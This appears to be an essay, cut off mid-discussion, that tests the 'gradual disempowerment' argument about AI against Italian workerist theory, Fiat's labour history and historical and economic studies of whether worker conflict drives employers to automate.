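# Worker resistance, technology choice and whether AI disempowerment is inevitable

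## What does it mean to call AI disempowerment inevitable?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them step by step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without a powerful system suddenly seizing control, which is the more familiar picture of AI catastrophe. In their account, firms, governments and audiences adopt AI because it does particular jobs better or more cheaply, and after enough of these decisions people have little influence over institutions that once depended on them.

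This account relies heavily on competitive necessity, the claim that actors that don't automate will be replaced by those that do. If that holds without exception, the outcome looks inevitable. Marxian thought about machinery gives reasons for doubt. Employers have sometimes introduced machines to win conflicts with workers, and workers have sometimes changed which machines were introduced and how they were run. But "inevitable" covers several claims, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

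### From dependence to disempowerment

Suppose an insurance company employs several hundred claims handlers, who read files, question policyholders and decide what to pay. The company needs them, so they have some influence. It has to pay them enough to stay, and a strike would halt settlements. The company also needs customers, most of whom buy their policies out of wages. Kulveit and colleagues start from relationships like these. They argue that large institutions serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The institutions also need human labour and thought to function, so they have to keep people able and willing to take part.

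The same reasoning applies to the state. A government that relies on wage earners for revenue and on the population for soldiers and clerks has a motive to keep people healthy and educated. Wilbin, summarising an interview with David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, reports his argument that liberal democracy is an "aberration" in history. On this view, it arose because a state could not keep up with its rivals in wealth or war unless its people were free and well schooled.

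In this argument, AI is a substitute for human workers. Earlier machines also replaced workers, but they left a wide range of work that only people could do, and displaced workers could move into it. Kulveit and colleagues consider systems that would match or beat people at most cognitive work, including management. If such a system settles claims for a fraction of a handler's salary, an insurer that buys it can cut its premiums, and an insurer that keeps its handlers must find some other way to hold its customers. Competition also pushes companies to automate higher-level decisions, since a company that insists on human approval for every investment or price change will tend to move more slowly than one that does not.

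People then lose influence as institutions depend on them less. Once the insurer can settle claims without its handlers, they have less leverage because withholding their work does less damage. The paper makes the same point about trade unions in general. Explicit controls such as spending and voting weaken too. People without wages have less to spend, so they have less influence over firms as consumers. Citizens may keep the vote, but a government risks less by ignoring them if its revenue comes from taxes on AI companies and it uses machines for policing.

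Losses in one domain can also lead to losses in another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying, AI-made news and entertainment can change what voters ask for, and more favorable laws then speed up the next round of replacement. The authors fear that people could eventually have too few resources to reverse the process, and perhaps too few to sustain themselves. All of this could happen without an AI system disobeying its owner. In Wilbin's summary, competition would produce a race to the bottom even if each person had an AI perfectly aligned with their wishes.

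The argument depends mostly on the premise about need, which is hard to test. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they hold considerable political influence through votes and legal entitlements. This suggests that institutions can keep serving people whose labour they do not use. A defender of the argument can answer that these states still depend on working citizens, many of them the pensioners' own children. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has yet seen a modern society without that dependence, so history provides no clear test of the premise.

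### How much the paper claims

The paper comes close to claiming strict inevitability in one line, where it predicts that decision-makers will face pressure to reduce human involvement and that those who resist "will eventually be displaced" by those who do not. Elsewhere it is more careful, describing what "could" or "would likely" happen. It also cites AI researcher Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50 per cent chance of an outcome of this kind, which is alarming but far from certain.

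Kulveit and colleagues also propose ways to prevent disempowerment, which would make little sense if they thought it unavoidable. They want researchers to measure human influence in each domain so that they can detect a decline early. They discuss limits on the role of AI, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI-generated revenue. They also look for ways to strengthen people's control, such as faster and more representative democratic procedures. They regard some of these measures as stopgaps, and Duvenaud concedes in the interview that work on remedies is still at a "beta" stage. Even so, Kulveit and colleagues conclude that it is "currently possible to intervene".

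The categorical line and the proposals are consistent because they apply to different actors. A single insurer may be unable to keep its claims handlers while its rivals dismiss theirs. A legislature that binds every insurer in the market removes the penalty for keeping them, at least until foreign firms undercut the rule. The paper is therefore best read as a conditional forecast that actors who hold out alone will not do so for long, and that humans will probably gradually lose their influence unless somebody changes the terms on which firms and states compete. That change would be difficult because the governments that would have to make it are themselves competing with one another, but the outcome is not strictly inevitable if it depends on whether they make it.

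### Invention, design, adoption and lasting loss

Critics tend to classify arguments of this type as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, applies this label to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. He distinguishes a strong form of determinism, in which technology follows its own logic and dictates social change, from a weaker form, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum still takes priority.

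In *Marx and the Machine*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1984) distinguishes the thesis that machines make history from the thesis that technical change has no social causes. One can hold either without the other. A historian may believe, for example, that the steam engine remade society and also that a particular society, with its markets and property law, produced the steam engine. The gradual disempowerment argument depends on something like the first thesis. It hardly depends on the second, because in this argument rivalry between firms and states drives adoption, and rivalry is a social arrangement.

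In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner observed that once market considerations govern the adoption of new techniques, technology comes to look like an impersonal force that nobody directs. He regarded determinism as the problem of a particular historical period, when people had unleashed technical change but had only rudimentary means of guiding it.

A person who calls AI disempowerment inevitable may mean that somebody will invent the technology, that one design will dominate, that employers will adopt it, or that its spread will lead to a lasting loss of human influence. The evidence for these claims varies widely in quality.

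The case for inevitability is strongest for invention. Heilbroner believed that productive technology follows a roughly fixed sequence, in which a society must master the steam-mill before it can build a hydroelectric plant. He pointed out that separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that most advances look like small steps in retrospect, and that scientists can say in general terms what will be possible decades ahead. He attributed these patterns to the limits of each age's knowledge and material skill. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, understood steam well enough but still struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder. Heilbroner claimed only to have made a plausible first case, and he accepted that societies differ greatly in how much effort they put into invention and where they direct it.

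The design of a technology can remain unsettled long after the technology itself is established. Trains can run on many widths of track, and engineering alone did not determine which width became standard in Britain or the United States. In Britain, as Jedlička recounts, it took a political decision, the Gauge Act of 1846, to end the "gauge war" between railway builders. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War hastened the adoption of the same gauge in place of more than twenty incompatible ones.

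The record on adoption is just as mixed. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but nobody used steam to power a mill until many centuries later. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but by Heilbroner's account they did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. They flourished in America, where the government backed them, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Employers can also adopt a technology that raises their costs. MacKenzie retells the case of Cyrus McCormick II, who installed pneumatic moulding machines in his Chicago farm-machinery works in the 1880s. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and McCormick gave them up after three years, by which time they had broken the iron moulders' union.

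The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, distinguishes having a technology from using it by saying that an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. The image is useful, but it leaves out people who adopt a technology because others pressure them to.

The insurer's case shows that one of these questions can be closed while another is open. Suppose systems that can settle claims already exist, so invention is closed. One version decides each claim and writes to the customer, while the other assembles the evidence and drafts a decision that a handler can change. If both are on sale and save about the same amount of money, design is open, and the insurer may choose on grounds other than cost, including how much discretion it wants its staff to have. If the only vendor sells the fully automatic version, design is closed for this buyer. Adoption may still be open,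 because some customers will pay more to deal with a person or because a union contract rules out dismissals.

The reverse can happen too. Premiums across the market may fall so far that any insurer without AI goes bankrupt. Insurers then have to adopt AI, but they can still choose between the two versions if each cuts costs enough. It can also be uncertain whether a system will be invented, even if insurers would have no choice about adopting it. Perhaps nobody has built a system that can handle disputed injury claims, and nobody knows whether a laboratory will pay for the work, yet every insurer would have to buy such a system within a year of its release.

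Even if the insurer had no choice at any point and the handlers are gone, people in general may not have lost influence for good. That depends on what happens in other industries, who owns the systems and who taxes them, whether a policyholder can appeal to a human being, and whether a later government could undo the change. Keeping the handlers does not by itself guarantee much human influence either, because a handler who must approve four hundred drafts a day makes hardly any decisions.

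It can be hard to tell which of these situations one is in. MacKenzie notes that the simplest way to defend any design is to call it technically necessary, so those who profit from a design have an interest in hiding the alternatives. Habit can hide them even from engineers. The opposite error is to assume that an alternative that existed on paper could have survived in use. An explanation has to show both that people had a choice and why they chose as they did.

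### What an employer buys

The Marxian writers look for that explanation in the employment relation. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx distinguishes labour-power, the capacity to work, from labour, the work actually done. An employer buys the capacity and must then turn it into work. The insurer pays a handler for a forty-hour week, but the contract cannot specify in advance how many files the handler will close or how carefully.

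Surplus value is the difference between the value workers add and the value of what they receive in wages. In Marx's theory, it is the source of profit. If a worker needs six hours of a ten-hour day to add value equal to the day's wage, the other four hours yield surplus value. Valorisation is production considered as the making of surplus value. Spinning cotton is always a labour process, with its particular fibres, tools and skills. Under capitalism it is also a valorisation process, and in that respect the fibres, tools and skills matter only for their effect on surplus value.

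An employer can increase that surplus by lengthening the day. If the ten hours become twelve and the wage stays the same, the surplus rises from four hours to six. Marx called this gain absolute surplus value. The employer can also raise output per hour. When the goods that workers live on take less labour to make, workers may produce the equivalent of their wage in five hours instead of six, which leaves five hours of surplus in a ten-hour day. This is relative surplus value. Machinery contributes chiefly to relative surplus value, but MacKenzie explains that in the short run it can also increase absolute surplus value by weakening the skilled workers who had resisted a longer day. Most economists today reject the theory of value behind this arithmetic, but the observation that an employer buys a capacity and has to get work out of it does not depend on that theory.

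Valorisation does imply a standing conflict between employers and workers. Early British textile merchants found that their home workers took Mondays off and embezzled the raw material, and the law did little to stop them. A machine can therefore raise profit by making goods more cheaply or by changing who controls the work, and the two effects often occur together. MacKenzie warns against explaining everything by control. Control matters to employers to the extent that profit depends on it. Supervisors cost money, skilled workers are often worth having, and employers can pursue valorisation without maximising control or removing the skill from every job.

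The Italian workerists of the 1960s, among them Raniero Panzieri and Mario Tronti, built a theory of capitalist development, known as *operaismo*, on this conflict. In their view, workers' struggles come first, and employers respond by reorganising production and bringing in machinery.

The American historian David Noble studied two methods of automating machine tools. Record-playback ran a tool from a recording of a machinist's movements, while numerical control ran it from coded instructions that were usually written away from the machine. Noble argued that American industry chose numerical control partly because it seemed likely to take control of the work away from machinists.

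The workerists and Noble wrote about factories, but their question also applies to the insurer. When an employer replaces people with a machine, how much does competition dictate the decision, and how much is the employer choosing, from several workable options, the one that leaves workers with the least power? If employers do have a choice, bargaining and law can influence decisions described as forced in the argument for gradual disempowerment. But if employers automate because workers resist, resistance might also lead them to replace workers sooner.

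## What did the Italian workerists claim about machines and class struggle?

Workerism began as a dispute within the Italian left over whether technical progress is good in itself. Italy industrialised very quickly in the 1950s, but some Communists and Socialists still denied that capitalism could develop the country. Others, as the historian Steve Wright recounts in *Storming Heaven* (2002), accepted that it was doing so but saw new technology as a progressive force, separate from the conflict between employers and workers. They thought a machine was rational whoever owned it, and that the problem was how capitalists used it.

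### Panzieri against neutral machines

Raniero Panzieri, who had sat on the Socialist Party's central committee, founded the journal *Quaderni Rossi* (Red Notebooks) in Turin in 1961. Its first issue included his *The capitalist use of machinery* (1961), an attack on people he called "objectivists". His main target was Silvio Leonardi, who had helped the CGIL, the left-wing union confederation, rethink its approach after a heavy defeat at the carmaker Fiat in 1955.

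As Panzieri presents him, Leonardi saw some value even in time-and-motion study, because a technician who times a job also has to study how people do it. He regarded the splitting of work into tiny tasks as a passing phase, after which automation would recombine them into more responsible jobs. He thought the technicians in these jobs would discover that private interests kept them from choosing the best technical solution, and would turn against those interests. Unions could therefore accept the reorganisation of the factories, correct its abuses and concentrate on wages and free time. This position has some common sense, since a socialist car factory would presumably also want to build a car in fewer hours.

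Panzieri answered with an argument from Marx's chapters on machinery. Workers sell their labour-power individually and begin to cooperate only after the sale, in a workplace the employer has arranged, so the extra output from cooperation looks like the employer's contribution. In the early workshops, where people used hand tools, production depended on craft skill and nothing set the pace independently of the workers, so employers had weak control and constantly had to deal with disobedience. Machinery strengthened their control because it runs at a speed the employer has chosen, and much of the operator's skill passes to the machine and its designers.

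The employer's authority also becomes harder to see. A worker can argue more easily with a foreman who tells her to hurry than with a conveyor, whose speed looks like a technical requirement even though a manager set it. Large systems of machines also need coordination, and the more closely one operation depends on the next, the more detailed the plan has to be. Panzieri called this planning a form of despotism, because workers must fit into a plan they had no part in making. He concluded that technical development was not a neutral process that capitalists then misused, because "capital has determined technological development".

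Panzieri took the argument further in *Surplus value and planning* (1964). Orthodox Marxists distinguished the forces of production, such as tools and techniques, from the relations of production, meaning who owns and who commands. They expected the forces to outgrow the relations and break them down. Panzieri replied that the relations are built into the forces, because capital has shaped the techniques themselves. A government that nationalised a factory but kept its methods would therefore keep much of the old authority, and he thought the Soviet Union had done this on a large scale. Following Marx, he also argued that wages can rise while workers become more dependent on their employers, so he refused to measure workers' power by their pay.

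Massimo Cacciari, a workerist in the 1960s, later criticised Panzieri's 1961 essay. According to Wright's summary, he thought Panzieri had confused the ideal of total control with achieving it, which is much harder. Managers may want complete control over an assembly line and fail to get it. Cacciari also disliked the phrase "capitalist use" because it suggests that somebody else could put the same machines to better use. Panzieri calls for a "socialist use of machines", although elsewhere in the essay he wants a "radically new rationality" in production.

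Workers who take over a factory will need different machines if authority lies in the machines' design, but if it lies in how managers run them, the workers can keep the equipment and change the rules. Panzieri argued from Marx's text and Leonardi's book without examining any particular machine, so he had no way to tell where authority lay.

### Tronti puts workers first

In Panzieri's account, employers act and workers resist. Mario Tronti, a Communist from Rome who wrote for the same journal, came to think this was the wrong way round. He started with a fairly modest claim in a 1962 essay on the factory and society, arguing that pressure from workers can force capital to change its internal composition, meaning the balance between machinery and labour.

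Tronti made a larger claim in *Lenin in England* (1964). He wrote that in advanced capitalism, development "becomes subordinated to working class struggles" and follows behind them. He admitted that he and his comrades had made a mistake by putting capitalist development first and workers second. The essay opened the first issue of the journal *Classe Operaia* (Working Class), and he reprinted it two years later in *Workers and Capital*, which became the main text of workerism.

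Tronti applied the reversal to world trade. He explained the growth of a unified world market by the need to control labour, whereas an economist might explain it by firms' search for customers. He believed that workers in different countries had begun to behave alike, and that capital had to unite internationally to respond. He gave no evidence for choosing between the two explanations, and said that the only way to prove the unity of the working class was to start organising it.

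Panzieri also thought resistance important, and even described it as the only limit on the development of capital. But this implies that capital was already developing, whereas Tronti believed that struggle caused it to develop. Panzieri wanted workers to take control of production, while Tronti wanted them to refuse their role as labour-power. In *The working class and development* (1970), Tronti called work the great enemy of the worker, even before capital.

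The disagreement broke up the group in 1963. Some of its younger members admired sabotage in the factories, but Panzieri considered sabotage a permanent sign of political defeat. According to Wright, Panzieri told an editorial meeting that Tronti had written "a philosophy of history of the working class", and that they probably agreed on nothing.

### The cycle of struggle and reorganisation

Together, the workerists' claims describe a cycle. A method of production brings certain workers together and makes output depend on them. Leonardi had noticed that one worker's lateness can affect a whole line of machines, and Panzieri seized on the remark because it meant that uncooperative workers could cause great disruption. Workers use this leverage to win higher pay, shorter hours or a slower pace, all of which tend to raise costs. The employer then changes the technique to need fewer or different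 workers. The new technique brings together a new workforce, which eventually finds its own ways to fight.

The workerists called what changes in this cycle class composition. Its technical side is how production organises people: what each of them does, with which skills and machines, and alongside whom. Its political side is how workers have responded to that situation through their own struggles, including whom they trust and what they will refuse to do. The technical side does not determine the political side, since workers on the same assembly line may be frightened in one decade and defiant in the next. But an employer can still damage a workforce's political organisation by abolishing the jobs around which it formed.

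Marx's account of the working day in Britain was the workerists' favourite example, and Panzieri goes through it in detail. The first mill owners to install new machines can produce for less than the going price and make exceptional profits. They lengthen the working day to make the most of this advantage. The advantage disappears once every mill has the machines, but each mill now employs fewer workers for a given amount of capital, so owners still want long hours to compensate. Workers resist, and eventually the state limits the day, as Parliament did in 1847 for women and young people in textile mills. Owners who can no longer add hours run the machines faster and give each worker more of them to tend.

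An example shows why this response appeals to them. Suppose the law cuts the working day from twelve hours to ten, and workers need six hours to add value equal to their wages. Surplus labour falls from six hours to four. If the owner then speeds up the machines so that workers do a fifth more work each hour, ten hours contain as much work as twelve did before, and workers cover their wages in five. The other five hours contain as much work as the original six surplus hours, so the owner recovers the whole loss.

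Tronti thought the episode proved that workers can force technical change on capital. It supports his 1962 claim, since a shorter day gives owners a clear reason to want faster machines. It gives less support to the 1964 claim that development follows struggle in general. Panzieri himself remarks that owners were first moved to mechanise by the prospect of exceptional profits. On this account, the mills had machines before the law changed because owners wanted to undercut one another. Workers' resistance then affected how fast the machines ran and how owners used them.

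The example also shows a limit of Tronti's term "capital", which he uses as if it were a single actor that responds to attacks. The textile trade had many owners, each watching the others, and none of them represented capital as a whole. The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on this kind of rivalry, and Tronti says very little about it.

### Fiat from the 1950s to 1980

The workerists knew Fiat better than any other company, and the cycle appears to have happened there twice. In 1949 the firm began to intensify work at its Turin plants by dividing it into smaller tasks. Wright recounts that after 1953 it installed machines that people could operate with little or no training. Managers deskilled or pushed aside the experienced workers on whom the left had relied and staffed the growing assembly lines with inexperienced young people. The CGIL's metalworkers lost the elections to Fiat's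 works committee in 1955, and for several years the company seemed immune to strikes.

Fiat's new workforce joined a national strike in 1962, and in the "hot autumn" of 1969 the company lost more than 15 million hours to strikes, according to the Italian news site FIRSTonline. Many were sudden stoppages by small groups. Because each workshop depended on the others, a few dozen people could halt production both before and after their own section of the line. From that autumn until 1980, FIRSTonline reports, every round of contract talks at the large Mirafiori plant brought strikes inside the factory. In March 1973 workers blockaded the plant, and the workerist group Potere Operaio (1973) studied the blockade for signs of how far workers could act independently.

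Fiat began using robots to weld car bodies in the 1970s, and from 1976 it developed a robotic welding system called Robogate. A workerist would say the company was reducing its dependence on people who could stop the line.

The confrontation came in 1980. *La lotta operaia alla Fiat del 1980*, a chronology by the Rome activist station Radio Onda Rossa, reports that Fiat announced on 5 September that it would place 24,000 employees, 22,000 of them manual workers, on a state-backed temporary layoff scheme. On 11 September Fiat announced 14,469 dismissals, which it suspended later that month when the government fell.

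The workers' five-week strike looked solid until October, when managers, foremen and moderate workers marched through Turin under the slogan "work is defended by working". The introduction to Marco Revelli's *1980: Defeat at Fiat* puts their number at about 20,000, although Italians remember it as the march of the forty thousand. The unions soon settled on terms that amounted to defeat.

The order of events fits the cycle well but leaves the causes uncertain. Fiat had already automated some of its welding with fixed equipment in the 1960s, before the great strikes. Robots also had an advantage unrelated to unrest, since manufacturers can reprogram them to weld different models. In the autumn of 1980, the company's immediate weapons were layoffs and a divided workforce, but Revelli (1982) argues in *Capital & Class* that long-run changes in the labour process had prepared the ground for management's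 offensive. That is plausible, but we would need records of the company's deliberations to know how much the fear of strikes influenced its decision to order the robots.

Defeating the workforce did not solve Fiat's commercial problems either. MuseoTorino, a history project on the city, attributes the company's recovery in the 1980s to drastic restructuring, massive government aid and a successful small car, the Uno. Fiat also still had a largely protected home market. The recovery was brief, and the unions' defeat had given senior managers a "dangerous illusion" that they had no problems left.

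The last step of the cycle, in which a new workforce starts to build up its strength, is hard to find at Mirafiori after 1980. No conflict on the scale of 1969 followed. Historian Matt Myers's *Time, Deindustrialisation and the Receding Horizon of Working-Class Activism* describes the disempowerment of Fiat's workers in Italian society, and finds that activists who had lost their jobs came to think mostly about the present. A workerist could answer that the new class composition formed elsewhere, perhaps among suppliers' staff or in service work. That may be right, but it also protects the theory from a case that doesn't fit it well.

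### Influence without control

In the essay that announced his reversal, Tronti warned that workers would not necessarily win. Workers force choices on capital, he wrote, but capital is better organised and turns those choices against them, so workers "run the risk of giving strength to capital". He concluded that workers had an immediate interest in opposing changes that their own struggles had brought about.

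Workers in the British mills who won a ten-hour day gained two hours to themselves, but then had to work harder in the ten that remained. Their resistance changed the technology without giving them a say in how it changed. This contradicts technological determinism, because a social conflict helped decide how the machines ran. But it gives people who want to keep machines out little reason for hope. A weaver loses her job whether her employer buys a power loom to break a strike or to match a rival, and the strike may lead him to buy it sooner.

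Tronti thought organisation could change this outcome, because a working class with a revolutionary party could exploit the reforms it forced on capital instead of suffering from them. In 1970 he went further and recommended that workers use wage demands to threaten to jam the economy, so that capital would have to modernise. He believed modernisation would serve workers better than it served capitalists, because development would also enlarge the working class.

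He and his comrades had sometimes explained labour-saving machinery as a response to insubordination. In the same essay, he said this was true only of a phase of capitalism that had ended. Employers still talked about automation, but he thought they did so mainly to threaten workers, as they had once done by saying that the unemployed were waiting to take their jobs. Such a threat can keep wages down even if the employer never buys the machine.

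Tronti conceded that industry might one day be technically able to manage with very few workers, but he expected capital to stop short of that point for political reasons. He thought workers' struggles drove development, so capital needed a working class and might even fight its own technical progress to preserve one. Some Marxists who write about AI no longer share this confidence. It is also hard to see who would restrain firms, unless a state or a cartel bound them all at once.

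### Could any evidence count against the thesis?

Workerist theory cannot explain why a particular firm bought a particular machine when it did, because it can accommodate whatever a firm does. If a company automates after a strike, a workerist can call the machines a response to the strike. If it automates in a quiet year, a workerist can say that the managers were anticipating trouble, or that the quiet was itself a kind of resistance, since Tronti listed "organised passivity" among the forms of working-class struggle. If the company does not automate at all, a workerist can say that its workers were too strong to allow it.

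Tronti was not much troubled by this. He wrote that working-class thought must leap beyond the evidence that "the intellectual cowardice of the petty-bourgeois" was always demanding. He also wanted political theory to judge whether particular struggles were correct, and rejected the idea that struggles might test the theory. Yet a few paragraphs earlier he had said that a scientific thesis must rest on solid historical fact, not political need. The fact he offered was the Paris rising of June 1848, after which, he claimed, workers had never left the stage. Even if this is true, it shows only that workers have been an important force, not that their struggles explain the course of technical change.

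Raffaele Sbardella belonged to both journals and later wrote one of the harshest criticisms of Tronti from the left. In *The NEP of Classe Operaia* (1980), he argues that Tronti had turned the working class into an ideal subject and treated everything it did as strategy, even acts that only showed how isolated and passive workers had become.

Sbardella recalls that the group predicted the workers' attack on capital would be permanent and keep growing. Instead, strikes declined during the downturn of the mid-1960s, and the journal went from eight issues in 1964 to one in 1967. Tronti and his closest associates kept the theory but rediscovered the value of the existing workers' parties, which they now regarded as instruments that the class would learn to use. Sbardella had his own political quarrel with Tronti, but the episode supports his complaint, since the theory's supporters reinterpreted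 the failure of their prediction.

The workerists' inquiries inside factories are better evidence. Early in 1961 Romano Alquati presented a report on Fiat, based largely on interviews with recently hired workers and long-standing union activists. Fiat had a reputation for good pay, valuable training and contented staff. But according to Wright, Alquati's group found that Fiat's wages had fallen behind those of many other Italian firms, that most workers hired since 1958 were still in the lowest grade, and that the careers promised to young technicians did not exist. The newer workers often called their work "absurd". Alquati concluded that conflict was likely to return to Fiat, though much of the left had given up on the company. Open strikes broke out there the following year.

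That forecast deserves some credit because it could have been wrong. But it concerned the willingness of Fiat's workers to fight, not why Fiat bought its machines. The report said almost nothing about machinery. Alquati turned to the subject in his next inquiry, at the office-machine maker Olivetti in Ivrea, about forty miles from Turin. About ten workplace activists from the Socialist Party helped him. Other employees were wary because earlier sociologists at the firm had helped speed up their work.

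At Olivetti the assembly line had taken over part of the foremen's job. Foremen still decided a worker's prospects in the firm, but otherwise they mostly dealt with irregularities on the line and low morale. Alquati also found that workers passed on ways of resisting through the network of tasks the company had designed for production. Technicians were important in this because they moved around the plant and saw more of it than others did.

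Some of Alquati's findings were unwelcome to a revolutionary. Certain employees worked so fast that their output set the piece-rate norms for everyone else, which their workmates called "ruffianism". He judged that workers in general were politically fragmented. Three years later, Tronti described the working class as a "compact social mass". Direct observation could at least show when a particular workforce did not fit that description.

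Wright values the inquiries but finds the Fiat report impressionistic. He calls the Olivetti study the most sustained piece of research in the journal. He credits Panzieri with a pioneering analysis of technology and with seeing that Italian capitalism could plan and grow, but thinks Panzieri overestimated how smoothly it would do so. In Wright's account, Tronti was right to insist that relations of production are relations of power, but he reached his main discoveries by logical deduction. Tronti also claimed that all of society had become a factory, yet he counted only manual workers in the largest firms as working class. After the split of 1963, Wright argues, the workerists sank into Tronti's theoretical framework.

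Many verdicts on workerism after its political defeat were harsher. The journalist Giorgio Bocca, whom Wright quotes in his conclusion, dismissed its ideas as closer to a drug than to serious analysis. The inquiries do not deserve that description, but they cannot settle whether struggle drives technical change. Alquati assumed that it does when he treated new machinery at Olivetti as a measure of the balance of power between the classes. To prove it, he would have needed to find out why managers had ordered the machines, or to compare firms with many strikes to similar firms with few.

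## Does conflict with workers lead employers to automate?

Historians have studied why managers ordered particular machines, and economists have compared industries where workers are strong with industries where they are weak. To test the workerist thesis against their work, we have to derive predictions from it that could fail. If struggle drives technical change, employers should buy more labour-saving machinery after strikes and where the law or a union gives workers bargaining power. They should also be keenest to automate jobs in which workers earn a rent, meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere.

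The rival explanation is that employers buy a machine when it costs less than the workers it replaces, whether or not there is conflict. Wages depend on how many workers are available, so if young people leave a farming district for the city, a harvester can become worth buying even where nobody has ever gone on strike.

It is hard to tell whether employers automate to escape conflict or to save on wages, because a successful strike also raises wages. Suppose a mill owner concedes a pay rise in March and orders new machines in June. He may want to be rid of the strikers, or he may only be responding to the higher wage bill. The most useful cases are therefore those in which only one motive is likely, because employers bought machines during a conflict although the machines saved no money, or bought them when labour was scarce but there was no conflict.

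### The self-acting mule

In the early nineteenth century, Lancashire's cotton mills depended on skilled men who worked the spinning mule, a machine that drew out and twisted several hundred threads at once. The self-acting mule automated much of the work these spinners had done by hand. Andrew Ure, a Scottish writer who admired the factory system, called it "a creation destined to restore order among the industrious classes". Marx used Ure's examples to criticize employers. He thought one could write a history of the inventions made since 1830 for the sole purpose of giving capital weapons against workers' revolts.

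Later historians have mostly confirmed that conflict played some part in the invention. MacKenzie cites Tine Bruland, who in 1982 re-examined the mule along with machines for printing calico and combing wool. She concluded that industrial conflict can "generate or focus technical change" in processes that are prone to conflict. If conflict only focused the change, its effect may have been modest. Engineers would probably have kept improving spinning machinery anyway, but strikes may have directed them to the part of the job that the most troublesome workers controlled. David Landes gives an account close to what the workerists would predict, in which textile manufacturers installed automatic spinning equipment and power looms in bursts, largely in response to strikes and other threats to their authority.

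Anthony Wallace, a historian of the American industry, agrees that inventors wanted to free manufacturers from the adult male spinners. But he describes those spinners as highly paid, as well as highly skilled and often independent-minded, so a mill owner who cared only about their pay would have wanted the same machine. He also denies that this motive explains the machine's spread to America.

William Lazonick studied what happened to the spinners afterwards, and his findings fit poorly with the accounts of both Ure and Marx. In Lancashire the men remained the chief operatives, now as "minders" of the self-acting mules. They built a strong union, won standard wage lists that protected their pay, and kept a fair degree of control over their working conditions.

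Their resistance explains part of this, but Lazonick found that employers also had reasons to keep them. Each minder worked with piecers, assistants who rejoined broken threads, and mill owners found this hierarchy indispensable. The hierarchy also affected how automatic the machines were. On the most automatic mules, a lapse of attention could leave snarls hidden inside the wound yarn. On slightly less automatic ones, the same lapse broke several hundred threads at once, an accident called a "sawney", which cost the minder piecework earnings. It was therefore rational for owners to use a less automatic mule than engineers could have built, because it exposed carelessness and reduced the minder's earnings when it happened.

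The self-acting mule is fair evidence that conflict with workers can prompt an invention, but it gives little reason to expect the invention to end the conflict. When New England mills introduced ring spinning, a different technique, people described it as a way to curb the "obstreperous" workers who minded self-acting mules.

Workers can also influence which machine employers adopt. According to Cynthia Cockburn's history of British typesetting, as summarised by MacKenzie, employers wanted a machine that would let them bypass well-paid, well-organised hand compositors. The Hattersley typesetter split the job into parts, which could have let employers bring in lower-paid boys and girls. The London compositors' union approved of the Linotype because it kept the job whole. The Linotype became the standard machine, and the men kept a good deal of control over it, partly by campaigning to exclude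 women. Conflict here seems to have affected which design employers adopted more than whether they mechanised.

### What employers wanted from machines

McCormick apparently accepted higher costs to break a union when he introduced moulding machines, so wages do not seem to explain his decision. MacKenzie takes the story from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who drew on Robert Ozanne's history of labour relations at the company.

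The high cost alone does not prove the motive. A manufacturer who had expected the new process to produce cheap castings might also have scrapped it after three years if it failed to do so. Ruling that out requires knowing what McCormick expected when he ordered the machines, and Winner relies on Ozanne's research for this. If the account is right, it is the clearest support among the nineteenth-century cases for conflict as a cause of automation in its own right.

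People in early nineteenth-century Britain widely agreed that strikes were a major reason for innovation, but MacKenzie points out that their agreement does not prove it. Inventors such as James Nasmyth gave their accounts after the event, and Ure's book is better evidence of what employers hoped for than of what they got. An inventor selling a machine also had a good reason to tell mill owners that it would end strikes. Later historians often had no better sources than Marx did, because few had studied individual innovations in enough detail.

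His other warning is that employers seek profit and value control only as a means to it. If so, a strike matters to an employer because it costs money, and a machine is only one way to avoid that cost. Some managers give workers more discretion and status to win their loyalty, a strategy that Andrew Friedman called "responsible autonomy". Others send the work out to people's homes. McCormick may have accepted three years of expensive castings because he expected to gain more in the long run from a weaker union. Employers would then weigh conflict together with labour cost, and the remaining question is how much conflict adds to the total.

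### Automation without a dispute

Employers have mechanised without facing a strike. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2014), the economists Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu studied the Mississippi flood of 1927, which drove many Black farm workers and tenants out of the flooded counties for good. Landowners there later mechanised more than those in similar counties that had stayed dry. A workerist might call leaving a form of refusal, and it was for many people who left the plantation South. But the flood determined which counties lost their workers, so differences in militancy are unlikely to explain the difference in machinery.

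In 1964 the United States ended the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican labourers to American farms each season. The government hoped this would raise farm wages. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018) that wages grew no faster in states that had relied on braceros than in states that had not. Tomato growers turned to mechanical harvesters, and farmers cut production of some crops that had no suitable machine.

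These two studies provide evidence that a shortage of workers leads employers to automate, but no evidence that conflict does. They also show how easily employers can use machines to make up for a shortage that might otherwise have put the remaining workers in a stronger position.

Plentiful labour can discourage employers from automating. MacKenzie cites Ruth Schwartz Cowan's argument that American clothing manufacturers automated little beyond the sewing machine, largely because successive waves of immigrant women supplied sewing skills cheaply. The women had learned to sew at home, at no expense to the manufacturers.

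### Robots and the threat to walk out

In 2013 American carmakers used about 20 fewer robots per thousand employees than German or Spanish ones. The limited evidence on robot prices suggests that they barely differ between large economies, so price is unlikely to explain the gap. Union agreements cover more than half of employees in most European countries and well under a fifth in the United States. Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, argues that the differences in robot use and union coverage are related, and that employers install robots partly to stop workers from claiming a share of the returns on the employers' investment.

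In his account, a carmaker has to build its plant and install its presses before it hires anyone and bargains over wages. By then it has sunk costs, meaning money it cannot recover if production stops. Workers can use this to demand higher wages, which economists call hold-up.

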